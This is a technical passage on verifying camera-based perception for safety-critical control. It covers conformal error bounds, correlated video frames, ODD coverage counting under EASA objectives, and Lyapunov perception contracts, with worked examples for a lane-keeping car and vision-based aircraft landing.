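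The controller in *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans with a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed version of the camera image will change after each command. A second network estimates the shape of the likely prediction error, and conformal prediction sets the size of that shape, so coverage does not depend on the second network being well calibrated. The method also calibrates a region that contains most of the known data, to limit how far the system strays from that data.

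The guarantee still assumes that errors in the closed loop are exchangeable with the calibration errors. A controller can break that assumption by steering the car to places that are rare in the calibration set. The assumption is hardest to justify when the calibration images came from a human driver or an older controller.

### Estimating how fast the error grows

Conformal prediction lets a stated share of errors exceed the bound, whereas the robustness condition of Dean and colleagues needs a slope S that limits the error everywhere near the training data. To estimate S, they collect further images within the radius r of each training point. For each image, they divide the change in perception error by the distance from the training point, and they take the largest ratio, Ŝ, as the estimate.

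The steepest slope could still lie between two samples. They therefore space the samples so that every point in the neighbourhood is within a small distance c of one of them (an arrangement known as an ε-cover) and add a safety margin:

S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + c/τ) + L·c/τ

L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby points, and τ is the smallest distance from the training point at which the steepest slope can occur. The margin follows from the spacing because a sample lies within c of the steepest point, and the errors at those two points differ by at most L·c.

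The lane-keeping car could tolerate a slope of 0.5 if the error at the centre was 0.1 m. Suppose the measured slope is 0.35, L is 1 and τ is 0.1 m. If every point is within c = 0.01 m of a sample, the bound on S is 0.385 + 0.1 = 0.485, so the model passes. Doubling c to 0.02 m raises the bound to 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.62, and the model fails.

Closer spacing quickly increases the number of samples needed. A grid needs (r/c)^d samples around each training point, where d is now the number of dimensions of the state. With r = 0.4 m and c = 0.01 m, that is 40 samples if only the sideways position matters. At the same relative spacing, three state variables require 64,000 samples and six require about 4.1 billion.

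The formula does not include the number of pixels, which is an advantage because each dashboard image in the CARLA experiments had 480,000. But this is because the basic theory treats the image as a function of the state alone. If fog density also affects the error, it counts as another dimension and multiplies the number of samples by 40 again.

Another difficulty is that developers have to assume L and τ. A lane detector that jumps from one painted line to another between two nearby positions has no finite L. In the experiments, the measured errors of all three perception methods followed the expected pattern as distance from the training data increased, but this supports the assumption only for those scenes.

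### From single frames to minutes of driving

A coverage figure for single frames can be less reassuring than it sounds. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) control simulated and real robots from camera images in *VISION-SLS*. They reduce each image to a few numbers, compare these with the values the true state should produce, and fit a smooth upper bound to the differences. They chose this approach partly because guarantees based on slopes tend to make controllers too cautious.

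In a simulated car park, the share of 500 random test positions with errors within the limit rose from 91.4% with 50 calibration points to 97.4% with 250 and 99% with 500. It was still 99% with 1,500 points, probably because the fitting procedure is designed to leave some outliers outside the limit. The 99% figure is also uncertain, since five breaches in 500 positions give a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval of 97.7% to 99.7% for the true coverage.

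Leeman and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot in an office. A constant error bound had 99.8% coverage along its trajectory, and the robot avoided the furniture in all three runs. If a camera at ten frames a second had the same breach rate throughout, there would be 1.2 breaches a minute, or 72 an hour. (The robot received five commands a second, which would halve those figures.)

As with model B's bad frames, the harm depends on whether the breaches are spread out or consecutive. If the 72 breaches occur independently, about 30% of minutes have none. If they are all consecutive, they last 7.2 seconds, and three consecutive errors of 0.5 m were enough to take the lane-keeping car out of bounds.

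Higher coverage makes breaches rarer, but the amount of test data needed to prove it rises steeply. A coverage of 99.999%, or "five nines", still means a breach every 2.8 hours on average, and Hoeffding's formula requires about 34.5 billion independent images at a tolerance of 0.00001. Dean and colleagues also note that some measures of tail error require billions of samples at that level. They add that the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing test data, does not generally give a reliable estimate of the largest error. No resample can contain an error larger than the largest one in the original data.

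Bounding the error over a whole run is often more useful. To keep all 600 frames of a one-minute drive within the bound with 99% probability, developers could require a breach rate of at most 1 in 60,000 per frame. Conformal prediction at that level needs at least 59,999 calibration errors. Developers could instead record 99 separate one-minute drives and use the largest error in each, which requires only 99 calibration values. If the drives are exchangeable with future ones, the largest of those values will bound the error throughout a new drive with 99% probability. But one bad frame in the 99 minutes sets the bound, which may then exceed the error budget.

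### Why neighbouring frames add little

Hoeffding's formula requires 34,500 independent images for a tolerance of 0.01. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames, but they are not independent. At 100 km/h the car moves less than 3 m between frames, so the camera records nearly the same road in the same light, and the model's errors tend to persist from one frame to the next.

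A common approximation shows the size of the effect. If breaches in successive frames have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades geometrically over time, n frames carry about as much information about the breach rate as

n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent frames. With ρ = 0.98, the hour of video is worth about 364. Hoeffding's tolerance at confidence 0.999 is then roughly 0.10 instead of 0.01, and it would take some 95 hours of video to bring it back down.

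Even 95 hours could be too few, because some correlations last much longer than a few seconds. For example, the 36,000 frames from an hour of driving in one rainstorm sample only that storm. EASA asks applicants to verify that their data are independent samples from the right distribution. For road video, it is safer to treat each drive or stretch of road as one sample and compare breach rates between them. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, a confidence figure based on the number of frames is too optimistic.

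### Conservative models for verification

When the error is a missed obstacle, the bound applies to the probability of detection. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate this probability conservatively for their emergency brake, in three steps.

One method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. All the intervals have to be correct together, so each needs a higher confidence than the overall result. With 42 bins, an overall confidence of 95% requires 99.88% per bin. The detection probability also changes within a bin, so the method fits a smooth curve to all the data by logistic regression and extends each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across the bin. For example, if the curve changes by 4 percentage points across a bin, an interval of 82–95% becomes 78–99%.

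A model of the whole loop combines these intervals with the car's dynamics and braking rules. A model checker, a program that works through the model's possible behaviours, then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision.

The researchers tested the method in CARLA with the YOLO11 detector. They collected 181,000 observations from 500 approaches at constant speed, then ran 500 separate braking tests from 50 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these tests, so the measured safety probability was about 34%. The computed range contained this value for every bin width they tried. The range from an earlier method, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, never contained it. With confidence intervals but without the final widening, the range contained it only for small bins. Wide bins contain more data but need more widening, which can make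 the range too broad to be of much use.

The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability. The paper reports that this largely held in its case studies and leaves the theory for future work.

Correlated frames are a problem here too. With 5 m bins, each of the 500 approaches contributes eight or nine frames to a bin, so the roughly 4,300 frames in a bin come from only 500 approaches. If the frames from one approach nearly always agree, the intervals should be about three times as wide. The model also treats each detection as a new random draw that depends only on the car's current state. A detector that misses an obstacle in fog may keep missing it for several seconds, and the model would underestimate how often that happens. Developers could correct for this by including the previous frame's result in the state, but this would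 create more bins with fewer observations in each.

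## Checking that the tests cover the operating conditions

An error bound applies only to conditions like those in the test data, so the developers of the lane-keeping car need to know which parts of the ODD their test images come from. They can measure this with ODD coverage. The result depends on how they divide the ODD and which combinations of conditions they consider relevant, so they have to decide both before they start counting.

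### From a list of factors to a list of missing tests

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) describes a procedure that ends with a list of untested combinations of operating conditions. Its examples come from aviation, but the steps also suit a car.

The testers first list the factors that define the ODD. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort such factors into environmental conditions, the vehicle's operating state, and the health of its parts. For the lane-keeping car, the list could be light, rainfall, visibility, paint wear, road curvature, speed, the car's sideways position and dirt on the lens. Sideways position is easy to forget because it is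 not a condition of the road, but it should be included because the model's error can grow as the car moves away from the lane centre.

Next, the testers group factors that describe similar conditions. For example, Stefani and colleagues suggest merging the type and intensity of precipitation. Two factors with five levels each have 25 combinations, while the merged factor might need only seven levels. But merging can hide differences that matter. Rain and fog both reduce visibility, but rain also leaves drops on the lens and makes the road reflect headlights. A single "poor visibility" factor would let a rain test count as a fog test. The testers can check for this by temporarily splitting the merged factor and looking for new failures.

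The testers then work out how the remaining factors depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics. At 100 km/h on a curve with a radius of 100 m, the sideways acceleration would be 7.7 m/s², more than tyres can usually provide on a wet road, so the testers can remove that combination. Other dependencies are only statistical. Fog is more common at dawn than at noon, but it does occur at noon. Stefani and colleagues would drop such unlikely combinations only if the certification authority agrees. Estimates of what is unlikely can also be wrong. If the test drivers recorded fog only in the mornings, testers relying on their data could wrongly conclude that there is no fog in the evening.

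After removing the impossible combinations, the testers divide each factor into bins. Wide bins can hide gaps, but narrow bins increase the number of combinations, so Stefani and colleagues use narrower bins for factors where they have more influence on safety. For the car, that could mean narrow bins for sideways position near the 0.4 m limit. The method needs factors with a natural order, so testers would convert time of day into ranges of illuminance. Factors without a natural order, perhaps the type of road surface, need separate treatment.

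Finally, the testers count the combinations their tests cover. A combination is covered once at least one test falls within it, and Stefani and colleagues require every remaining combination to be covered. The testers turn the uncovered combinations into new scenarios, run them and count again.

### Full combinations and pairs

The car's ODD has eight factors with five levels each, which gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations before the testers remove any. Recording ten seconds of video for each would take 45 days without a break, even if the right weather were always available.

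Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of levels from two factors occurs in at least one test. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, which makes 700 combinations in total. Each test sets every factor to one level, so it covers 28 of these combinations.

At least 25 tests are necessary, since any two factors have 25 pairs of levels. For six factors, 25 tests are enough. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 4 and two factors, a and b, run through all 25 of their pairs, the other four factors can be set to the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. Any two of the six factors then go through all 25 pairs. The seventh and eighth factors can copy a and b. This misses the 20 pairs in which a differs from its copy and the 20 in which b differs from its copy, but another 20 tests can cover both sets together.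 So 45 tests cover all 700 pairs, and search software can usually find a somewhat smaller set.

EASA objectives LM-16 and IMP-12 require applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of ODD parameters, for the trained model and again for the finished component that contains it.

Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that the tests include every combination of three or more levels. Eight factors have 7,000 triples of levels, and each test includes 56 of them, so 45 tests include at most 2,520, or 36%. If the lane model fails only when low light, heavy rain and worn paint occur together, the tests will probably miss the failure. For combinations of four levels, the share is at most 7%. It is unclear whether the usual argument for pairwise testing, that most software faults depend on only one or two factors, holds for neural networks, because their output can depend on everything in the image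 at once.

One image per pair is also far too few to bound the error. At the earlier tolerance of 0.01 and confidence of 0.999, Hoeffding's formula requires about 67,300 independent images per pair for the bounds to hold for all 700 pairs together, or at least 1.7 million images in total. The same guarantee for all 390,625 full combinations would take about 39 billion images. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) therefore distinguishes completeness, meaning that every scenario has some data, from sufficient support, meaning that every scenario has enough.

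### A test on a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues applied their procedure to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They used five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time to their closest approach (60 bins) and the system's previous advisory (9 values). These give 55,296,000 combinations.

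The researchers then set two variables aside, which divided the number of combinations by 32 × 9 = 288. The other aircraft flew level in all their scenarios, so its vertical speed needed only one bin. They left out the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions and movements of the aircraft.

Two physical constraints reduced the number of states further. The first removed states in which the aircraft could not come within 100 ft of each other's altitude in the time left. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, so with ten seconds left, only altitude differences up to about 630 ft matter. With more than 26 seconds left, the whole range of 1,500 ft matters. The second removed states in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically.

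| Stage | Combinations | Filled by recorded data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | not reported | not reported |
| Two variables set aside | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Physical constraints applied | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The data consisted of 1.97 million rows from the group's earlier work and were not designed for coverage. If these rows had been scattered at random over the 192,000 combinations, only about seven combinations would have stayed empty. Instead, the average filled combination contained about 305 rows, probably because successive moments of an encounter resemble each other. Applying the constraints lowered coverage because it removed 69% of the filled combinations.

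The study's abstract reports a reduction of roughly 60% that preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this refers only to the step from 192,000 to 76,416. Nearly all of the reduction from the original 55 million came from setting the two variables aside, which narrows the scope of the tests rather than removing impossible cases. Testing all 76,416 combinations would therefore not cover encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends, or show whether the system behaves correctly after each possible previous advisory.

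The constraints also remove some dangerous states, because two aircraft can be moving apart and still pass too close to each other. For example, if the pilot's aircraft is 50 ft below the other and descending at 300 ft per minute three seconds before the closest approach, it will be only 65 ft below at that point, which is within the study's limit of 100 ft. Applying both constraints at the centre of each bin gives exactly the published total of 76,416, which confirms that the researchers removed such states. In 474 of the removed combinations, the aircraft would pass within 100 ft vertically if neither changed its vertical speed. Restoring them would lengthen the list by only 0.6%, but they include some of the closest encounters in the ODD.

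Gaps in coverage would be harder to fill for a perception model. The inputs to VerticalCAS are a few state variables, so testers can fill a gap by choosing numbers inside an empty bin and running a simulation. An image depends on many more than eight factors, so testers would have to either find the missing combination of conditions, such as a certain road in certain weather, or generate the image. EASA would ideally have applicants collect test data from real sources and add synthetic data where appropriate, for instance for conditions at the limits of the operational design domain (ODD).

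### Completeness and representativeness

EASA's objective DM-08 is for applicants to confirm that their ODD and data sets are appropriate. Among other things, the test data have to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

Completeness means that every relevant part of the ODD has data. EASA suggests, among other checks, dividing the ODD into a grid and counting the data points in each cell, much as Stefani and colleagues do. Representativeness means that conditions occur in the data as often as they do in operation. For simple factors such as time of day or image brightness, applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution in the data with the distribution in operation.

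A single test set can't easily match how often conditions occur on the road and also include enough examples of rare ones. If a combination of conditions makes up 1 in 100,000 frames on the road, a representative sample needs about 460,000 independent frames to have a 99% chance of including it even once. A test set with the same number of frames for every combination includes plenty of examples of it, but doesn't reflect how often it occurs.

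The mix of conditions in the test set can change the result considerably. If fog makes up 1% of driving, the earlier model that exceeds its error bound only in fog has a breach rate of 1% on a representative test set, but 33% on one with equal amounts of dry weather, rain and fog. The 1% rate is the right one for predicting breaches per hour, but developers might overlook the problem if they saw only that figure. They would notice it at 33%, although that rate is useless as a prediction.

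Stefani and colleagues give every combination equal weight, and acknowledge that this can direct effort towards rare conditions. They contrast equal weighting with a software engineering method that selects test inputs according to how often users will need them. For the car, the best solution is probably to collect data evenly across conditions, report a breach rate for each condition, and weight the rates by frequency afterwards. The foggy model's overall breach rate is then 1% where fog makes up 1% of driving, and 5% in a valley where it makes up 5%. The frequencies may be uncertain, but errors in them do not affect the breach rate for each condition.

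Objective LM-12 concerns the model instead of the data. Applicants have to verify that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases. By stability, EASA means here that small disturbances of the input, such as sensor noise, have little effect on the output. (This is different from the stability of the control loop, and from error stability across training runs.)

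LM-16 requires coverage of the whole ODD for stability but only of pairs for performance. One justification for the difference is that testers can add noise to images they already have. Processing ten noisy copies of one image from each of the 390,625 combinations would take about 11 hours at 100 images a second, though obtaining the original images would be harder.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not prescribe the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. EASA also does not define the "necessary" level of completeness. These objectives come from Issue 02 of its guidance, published in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which would extend the guidance to more AI techniques and to systems with little or no human involvement during operation.

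EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a research project that tested methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024), in *MLEAP Final Report*, identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties and found no method that isolated even a few of them. The methods produced usable results for tables and images but not for speech. The report calls the information the methods provide "fuzzy" and concludes that experts have to interpret it and that no single tool is enough.

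### Other ways to measure coverage

Stefani and colleagues also review methods that do not count combinations of bins. The simplest uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the test points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Every point inside counts as covered, however far it is from the nearest test. For the car's eight factors, 256 tests at the corners of the grid would give 100% coverage, even with no tests in ordinary conditions.

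Another method draws a sphere around each test and adds up the volumes. The total depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100% of the operating range. If rainfall ranges from 0 to 50 mm per hour and each test covers 10 mm per hour on either side, tests at 10, 30 and 50 mm per hour add up to 60 mm per hour, or 120% of the range.

Density estimation spreads each test point into a small hill and adds the hills together, so low areas show where tests are sparse. According to Stefani and colleagues, it works better than the convex hull when there are many factors. Testers still have to choose the width of the hills and decide what density is too low.

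Clustering reduces the number of tests by grouping similar scenarios so that testers can run a few from each group. Stefani and colleagues object that the version they review does not account for complex interactions between factors. If the scenarios come from recorded drives, clustering also cannot reveal conditions that no drive included.

Micro-ODDs are small parts of the operational design domain (ODD), each with its own tests. Developers argue that the tests for each part are complete, then combine these arguments into one for the whole ODD. Each part could have its own error bound, such as one for heavy rain and another for dry roads. The developers would also have to show that the parts together cover the whole ODD.

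EASA also mentions principal component analysis, which projects the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot so that experts can look for empty areas. A plot with no empty areas can still be misleading. The pairwise tests, for example, fill every plot of two factors but leave 99.99% of the combinations of all the factors untested.

For the lane-keeping car, bins are the most practical starting point because each gap in the tests is a specific combination of conditions, such as heavy rain at night with worn paint, that a test driver can go and look for. Density estimates can then show whether the tests within a bin cover only a small part of it.

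#### Coverage in the model's learned features

Testers of conventional aviation software check that their tests have run every part of the program. This check is almost useless for a neural network, because a single image can activate all of its neurons to some degree. It is more useful to examine the features, the numbers that the network computes from an image before it produces its estimate. If many images from normal driving have features unlike those of any test image, the tests are missing something, even if nobody can name the missing condition.

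EASA describes a general version of this idea, in which a function takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the ODD. Developers check that this probability is high for data from inside the ODD and low for data from outside it. The check doesn't require labels for the car's true position, so developers can use ordinary recordings. It also helps with images, since EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background.

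The drawback is that the features come from the model under test. Stefani and colleagues warn that inputs with different meanings can have nearly the same features. A lane model that has not learned to distinguish wet roads from dry ones might give both similar features, so wet roads would appear to be covered even if the tests included only dry roads. Retraining also changes the features, so testers have to measure coverage again for each new version. Stefani and colleagues regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary, which seems right, because the grid of conditions stays the same when the model changes, and the features can reveal conditions that the grid leaves out.

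### What a single test in a bin can show

The main objection to counting filled bins is that one passing test fills a bin without showing that the model works throughout it. With 95% confidence, a single pass rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Stefani and colleagues accept the point but reply that coverage is still necessary for safety, though not sufficient. They cite a model from software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, this produces a wrong internal state, and that state affects the output. Filling a bin meets only the first condition. They suggest that developers could go further by inserting faults and checking whether the tests in each region detect them.

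A limit on how fast the error can change also makes each test more informative. In the earlier calculation of the error's slope, L = 1 meant that the error could change by at most 0.1 m over 0.1 m of sideways movement. If the bins for sideways position are 0.1 m wide and the model's error in one test is 0.15 m, the error is at most 0.25 m anywhere in that bin, which is within the budget of 0.30 m. This holds only while the other seven factors stay the same. Developers rarely have such a limit for rain or worn paint, and without one they need many tests in each bin.

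By the same reasoning, "necessary" is too strong for very narrow bins. With bins 0.05 m wide, the error in the neighbouring bin could also reach at most 0.25 m, so the budget would not require a separate test there. Whether a gap matters therefore depends partly on how the testers chose the bins. Even a bin with many passing tests can contain a hazard that none of them triggers.

### Conditions missing from the list

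Every method that counts combinations depends on the list of factors. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, cites the British taxonomy PAS 1883, which states that a list of attributes for an operational design domain (ODD) can never be exhaustive. The international standard ISO 34503 uses the same taxonomy in its format for defining ODDs, which gives developers a common vocabulary but doesn't ensure that they have included every relevant condition. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for ODDs, therefore measures completeness against a chosen taxonomy, and developers have to place every attribute in it either inside or outside the ODD. ASAM also distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, the conditions a vehicle actually encounters. The vehicle has to detect when these conditions fall outside the ODD.

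Kaakai and colleagues define the operational design domain (ODD) by the data a model can encounter, rather than by scenarios. One of their examples is a model used during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft. Too few data exist for take-offs below sea level, so the developers limit the model to altitudes above zero, and the component around the model has to handle the rest of the range. If the developers forgot that cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, the actual ODD would be larger than the one they specified and tested.

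Their categories also include two kinds of data that would distort a count of filled bins. One is the inlier, a faulty data point that appears to lie inside the ODD. For example, a take-off record at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 ft is outside the permitted range, but if somebody enters the altitude as 2,000 ft, the record fills a bin in the middle of the ODD.

A novelty is a data point that lies inside the ODD as described, but would fall outside it if the description included one more factor. For example, repair crews seal cracks in some roads with strips of tar, which can look like lane lines when they are wet and the sun is low. An image of such a road can be within the permitted range on all eight of the car's factors, so the count would include it as an ordinary wet road.

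Tags such as "night" or "rain" make omissions of this kind more likely. "Night", for example, applies to both a brightly lit motorway and an unlit one. Measured values are more precise. Rabe gives the example of a minimum illuminance of 500 lux, and Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur as possible factors for cameras. Testers can calculate those three from the images themselves, even untagged ones.

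Rabe plans to assign images from three public driving datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, to the scenarios of a formally defined ODD. The method would then identify scenarios with too few images and remove images that the ODD does not require. Rabe states in the abstract that this allows much smaller datasets without loss of performance, but lists the experiments that would test this as future work.

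Testers can also use their own results to find missing factors. If the model's errors differ widely between two images that match on every listed factor, an unlisted factor may explain the difference. Adding the angle of the sun as a ninth factor with five levels would raise the number of full combinations from 390,625 to 1,953,125, but the number of pairs only from 700 to 900.

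## Narrowing the operating conditions to those where the loop is stable

If the lane model exceeds its error budget only in dense fog, the developers can exclude dense fog from the ODD instead of rejecting the model. The exact boundary is hard to set because fog, light and the angle of the sun affect the image together, and a large error matters only if it stops the car from returning to the lane centre. Perception contracts offer a way to calculate this boundary.

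### What a perception contract is

A perception contract assigns to each state of the system a set of estimates that the model might return there. The contract must meet two conditions. The first, conformance, means that the set contains the model's actual estimate in every state and under every operating condition in the ODD. The second, correctness, means that the loop stays safe or stable whichever estimate in the set the controller receives. Widening the sets makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove, because a very wide set includes estimates that would steer the car out of its lane.

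An article in Nautilus compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit never speeds.

A contract can be more precise than a single error bound. The lane-keeping car's next deviation is x − 0.5·y + w, where x is its current deviation, y is the model's estimate of x, and w is a gust of at most 0.05 m. If the car is 0.3 m left of centre, it ends the step closer to the centre for any estimate between 0.10 m and 1.10 m. The model can therefore underestimate the deviation by almost 0.2 m or overestimate it by almost 0.8 m. A single bound would have to keep errors in both directions below 0.2 m.

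A contract can also account for a bias. Suppose the model underestimates every deviation by 30%, give or take 0.05 m. A contract centred on 0.7·x with a radius of 0.05 m proves that the car moves inward whenever it is more than about 0.21 m from the centre. The plain error bound for the same model, 0.17 m over the permitted range, proves this only beyond 0.27 m.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built sets of this kind for a simulated electric car that finds its lane with LaneNet. They divided the car's states into regions, used linear regression to find the centre of the set in each, and calculated the largest radius that excluded every estimate that could break the safety requirement. This guarantees correctness, so they only had to measure conformance, the share of LaneNet's outputs that fell inside the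 sets. Conformance could exceed 90% with small regions and a narrow range of conditions, but it was poor in some parts of the state space because the safety requirement was strict. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) later named the idea "perception contracts" in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*.

### Lyapunov functions

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) require the system to be stable, meaning that it approaches a target set of states over time. They prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number that is low inside the target set and higher everywhere outside it. If the number falls wherever the system is outside the target set, the system must approach that set. Engineers can check this condition state by state, without calculating the paths the system might take.

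Under a contract, a state can lead to a different movement for each estimate in the set, rather than the single movement it would lead to with perfect perception. The Lyapunov function has to fall for all of these movements. If it rose for even one, the model could keep returning that kind of estimate, perhaps because of low sun, and the car could drift outward. Because the function falls for every estimate, the proof covers every sequence of estimates within the sets, so the light can change during a drive as long as it stays within the ODD.

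For the lane-keeping car, distance from the lane centre can serve as the Lyapunov function. If the contract allows estimates within r of the true position, the distance shrinks whenever the car is more than r + 0.10 m from the centre. With r = 0.30 m, this threshold is 0.40 m, the edge of the permitted range, which matches the error budget.

A suitable function is harder to find for an aircraft. Li and colleagues suggest starting with the one that proves the controller stable under perfect perception. If the check fails, the loop may still be stable, since another function might have worked. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares Lyapunov analysis with two alternatives, contraction analysis and reachability analysis, which are less conservative but take more computation.

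### The DaReLPC algorithm

Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaReLPC (Data and Requirement Guided Lyapunov Perception Contract), constructs a contract and an ODD together. The developers supply a region of states, a target set, a Lyapunov function, an initial range of environments and one nominal environment in which they expect the system to work. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random combinations of state and environment, and run the perception model on each. Hoeffding's inequality determines how many are necessary.
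2. Fit the centre of the contract by regression, which gives the typical estimate for each state.
3. Fit the radius by quantile regression, so that a chosen share of the samples lies inside the contract. The radius can be larger in some states than in others.
4. Divide the states into small cells. For each cell outside the target, compute an upper limit on how fast the Lyapunov function can change, over all the states in the cell and all the estimates the contract allows. If the limit is negative in every cell, stop and return the contract and the current range of environments.
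5. Otherwise, shrink the range of environments towards the nominal one and start again.

Step 4 uses CROWN, a tool that bounds a function's output over a whole box of inputs. Checking only the corners or centres of the cells could miss a state where the Lyapunov function rises.

Suppose the lane model's error is at most 0.1 + 0.5·f metres, where f is the density of fog on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers want the car to return to within 0.3 m of the centre, and they halve the range of fog after each failure. For simplicity, the contract here covers every error.

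| Densest fog in the ODD | Contract radius | Car certain to move inward beyond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 m | 0.70 m | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.35 m | 0.45 m | fails |
| 0.25 | 0.23 m | 0.33 m | fails |
| 0.125 | 0.16 m | 0.26 m | passes |

Fog up to a density of 0.2 would also have passed, so halving the range excludes some usable conditions. Smaller steps would keep more of them but would require more rounds of fitting and checking.

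### The landing study

Li and colleagues applied DaReLPC to a system that uses a camera to land a fixed-wing aircraft at airports without expensive instrument landing equipment. The approach starts 2,300 m from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees and 10 m/s. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. Onboard sensors measure its orientation directly.

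The target is a position error below 3.6 m relative to the planned path. The Lyapunov function is half the squared position error plus a term for orientation error. The target set contains all states where this function is at most 3.6²/2 = 6.48.

The researchers used images from the Gazebo simulator and Google Earth. In Gazebo, they varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians, or about −6 to 34 degrees. The nominal environment had a light level of 1.0 and an angle of zero. The Google Earth images showed Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light levels from 0.6 to 1 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. For both sources, DaReLPC found a contract and a set of conditions under which it showed the system to be stable.

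These sets of conditions had irregular shapes. An earlier analysis of the landing system, also in simulation, shows how this can happen. It used a similar algorithm, but checked whether the aircraft stayed inside a series of shrinking boxes on its way to the runway. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed many conditions with light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a patch close to the nominal light level, with light of 0.95 to 1.1 and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare hid the key points on the runway. At the same sun angles but with light of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception was reliable because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. Separate limits on light and sun angle could not describe this ODD, because they would either include conditions with glare or exclude usable ones.

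The earlier analysis also included more simulated landings to test its results. All 30 landings in the retained conditions met the requirement, while 8 of the 10 in the removed conditions violated it. The boundary was therefore informative but somewhat conservative, since it excluded two landings that met the requirement.

The starting position mattered too. The successful analysis covered starting heights from 118 to 122 m. With a wider starting region, including heights from 100 to 140 m, the algorithm found a combination of starting states and conditions in which all 30 simulated landings failed. An ODD for this system would have to specify where the approach begins as well as the lighting conditions.

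#### Does the contract tighten as the conditions narrow?

This kind of algorithm is certain to find a valid contract only if the contract tightens around the model's nominal behaviour as the range of environments shrinks. The earlier analysis tested this condition with 80,000 samples and a conformance target of 85%. After three rounds of shrinking, 71,215 samples remained and measured conformance had risen from 85.9% to 87.5%. After six rounds, 62,638 samples remained and conformance was 89.1%. Each contract lay inside the previous one. These results support the condition for the landing system, although six rounds cannot establish what happens in the limit.

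A racing drone with twelve state variables was a harder case. Its perception was so sensitive to fog and light that the researchers set the conformance target at only 70%. The algorithm took 23 rounds to find a safe set of conditions. The drone met the requirement in all 20 simulated flights inside that set and violated it in 19 of 20 outside. Because the target allows up to 30% of estimates to fall outside the contract, the simulated flights are better evidence of safety than the proof.

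### Gaps between the proof and the aircraft

The stability theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. Sampling shows with high confidence only that most estimates do so under the distribution the developers chose. Li and colleagues prove this weaker statement in one proposition, but their theorem on the algorithm's output assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract.

In the earlier analysis, the target conformance was 90%, and measured conformance was 92.4% on the 40,000 training samples and 98.6% in the 30 test landings. Even at 98.6%, about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract. In one landing the aircraft remained safe but strayed further than the analysis had calculated it could, which complete conformance would have ruled out.

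The estimates that a contract misses can all come from one condition, as with the lane model that fails only in fog. The patch of glare made up about 3% of the range of light and sun angles, so a contract with 90% conformance under uniform sampling could miss every estimate in it. The algorithm still found the patch because one of its steps removes conditions where the estimates are far from the true values. But that step would not have run if the first contract had already kept the aircraft inside the shrinking boxes.

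Hsieh and colleagues warn against interpreting the share of estimates that fall within the contract as the probability that the whole system is safe. Interpreting it that way would require knowing how the test distribution relates to the states and conditions the vehicle encounters.

The way Li and colleagues measure conformance also has a statistical problem. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed in advance, but their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to calculate conformance, then chooses which environments to keep after seeing the results. With tens of thousands of samples and a simple regression, the algorithm probably overestimates conformance only slightly. Developers can avoid this bias by measuring the final contract's conformance on new samples from the final ODD.

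#### Stability without a deadline

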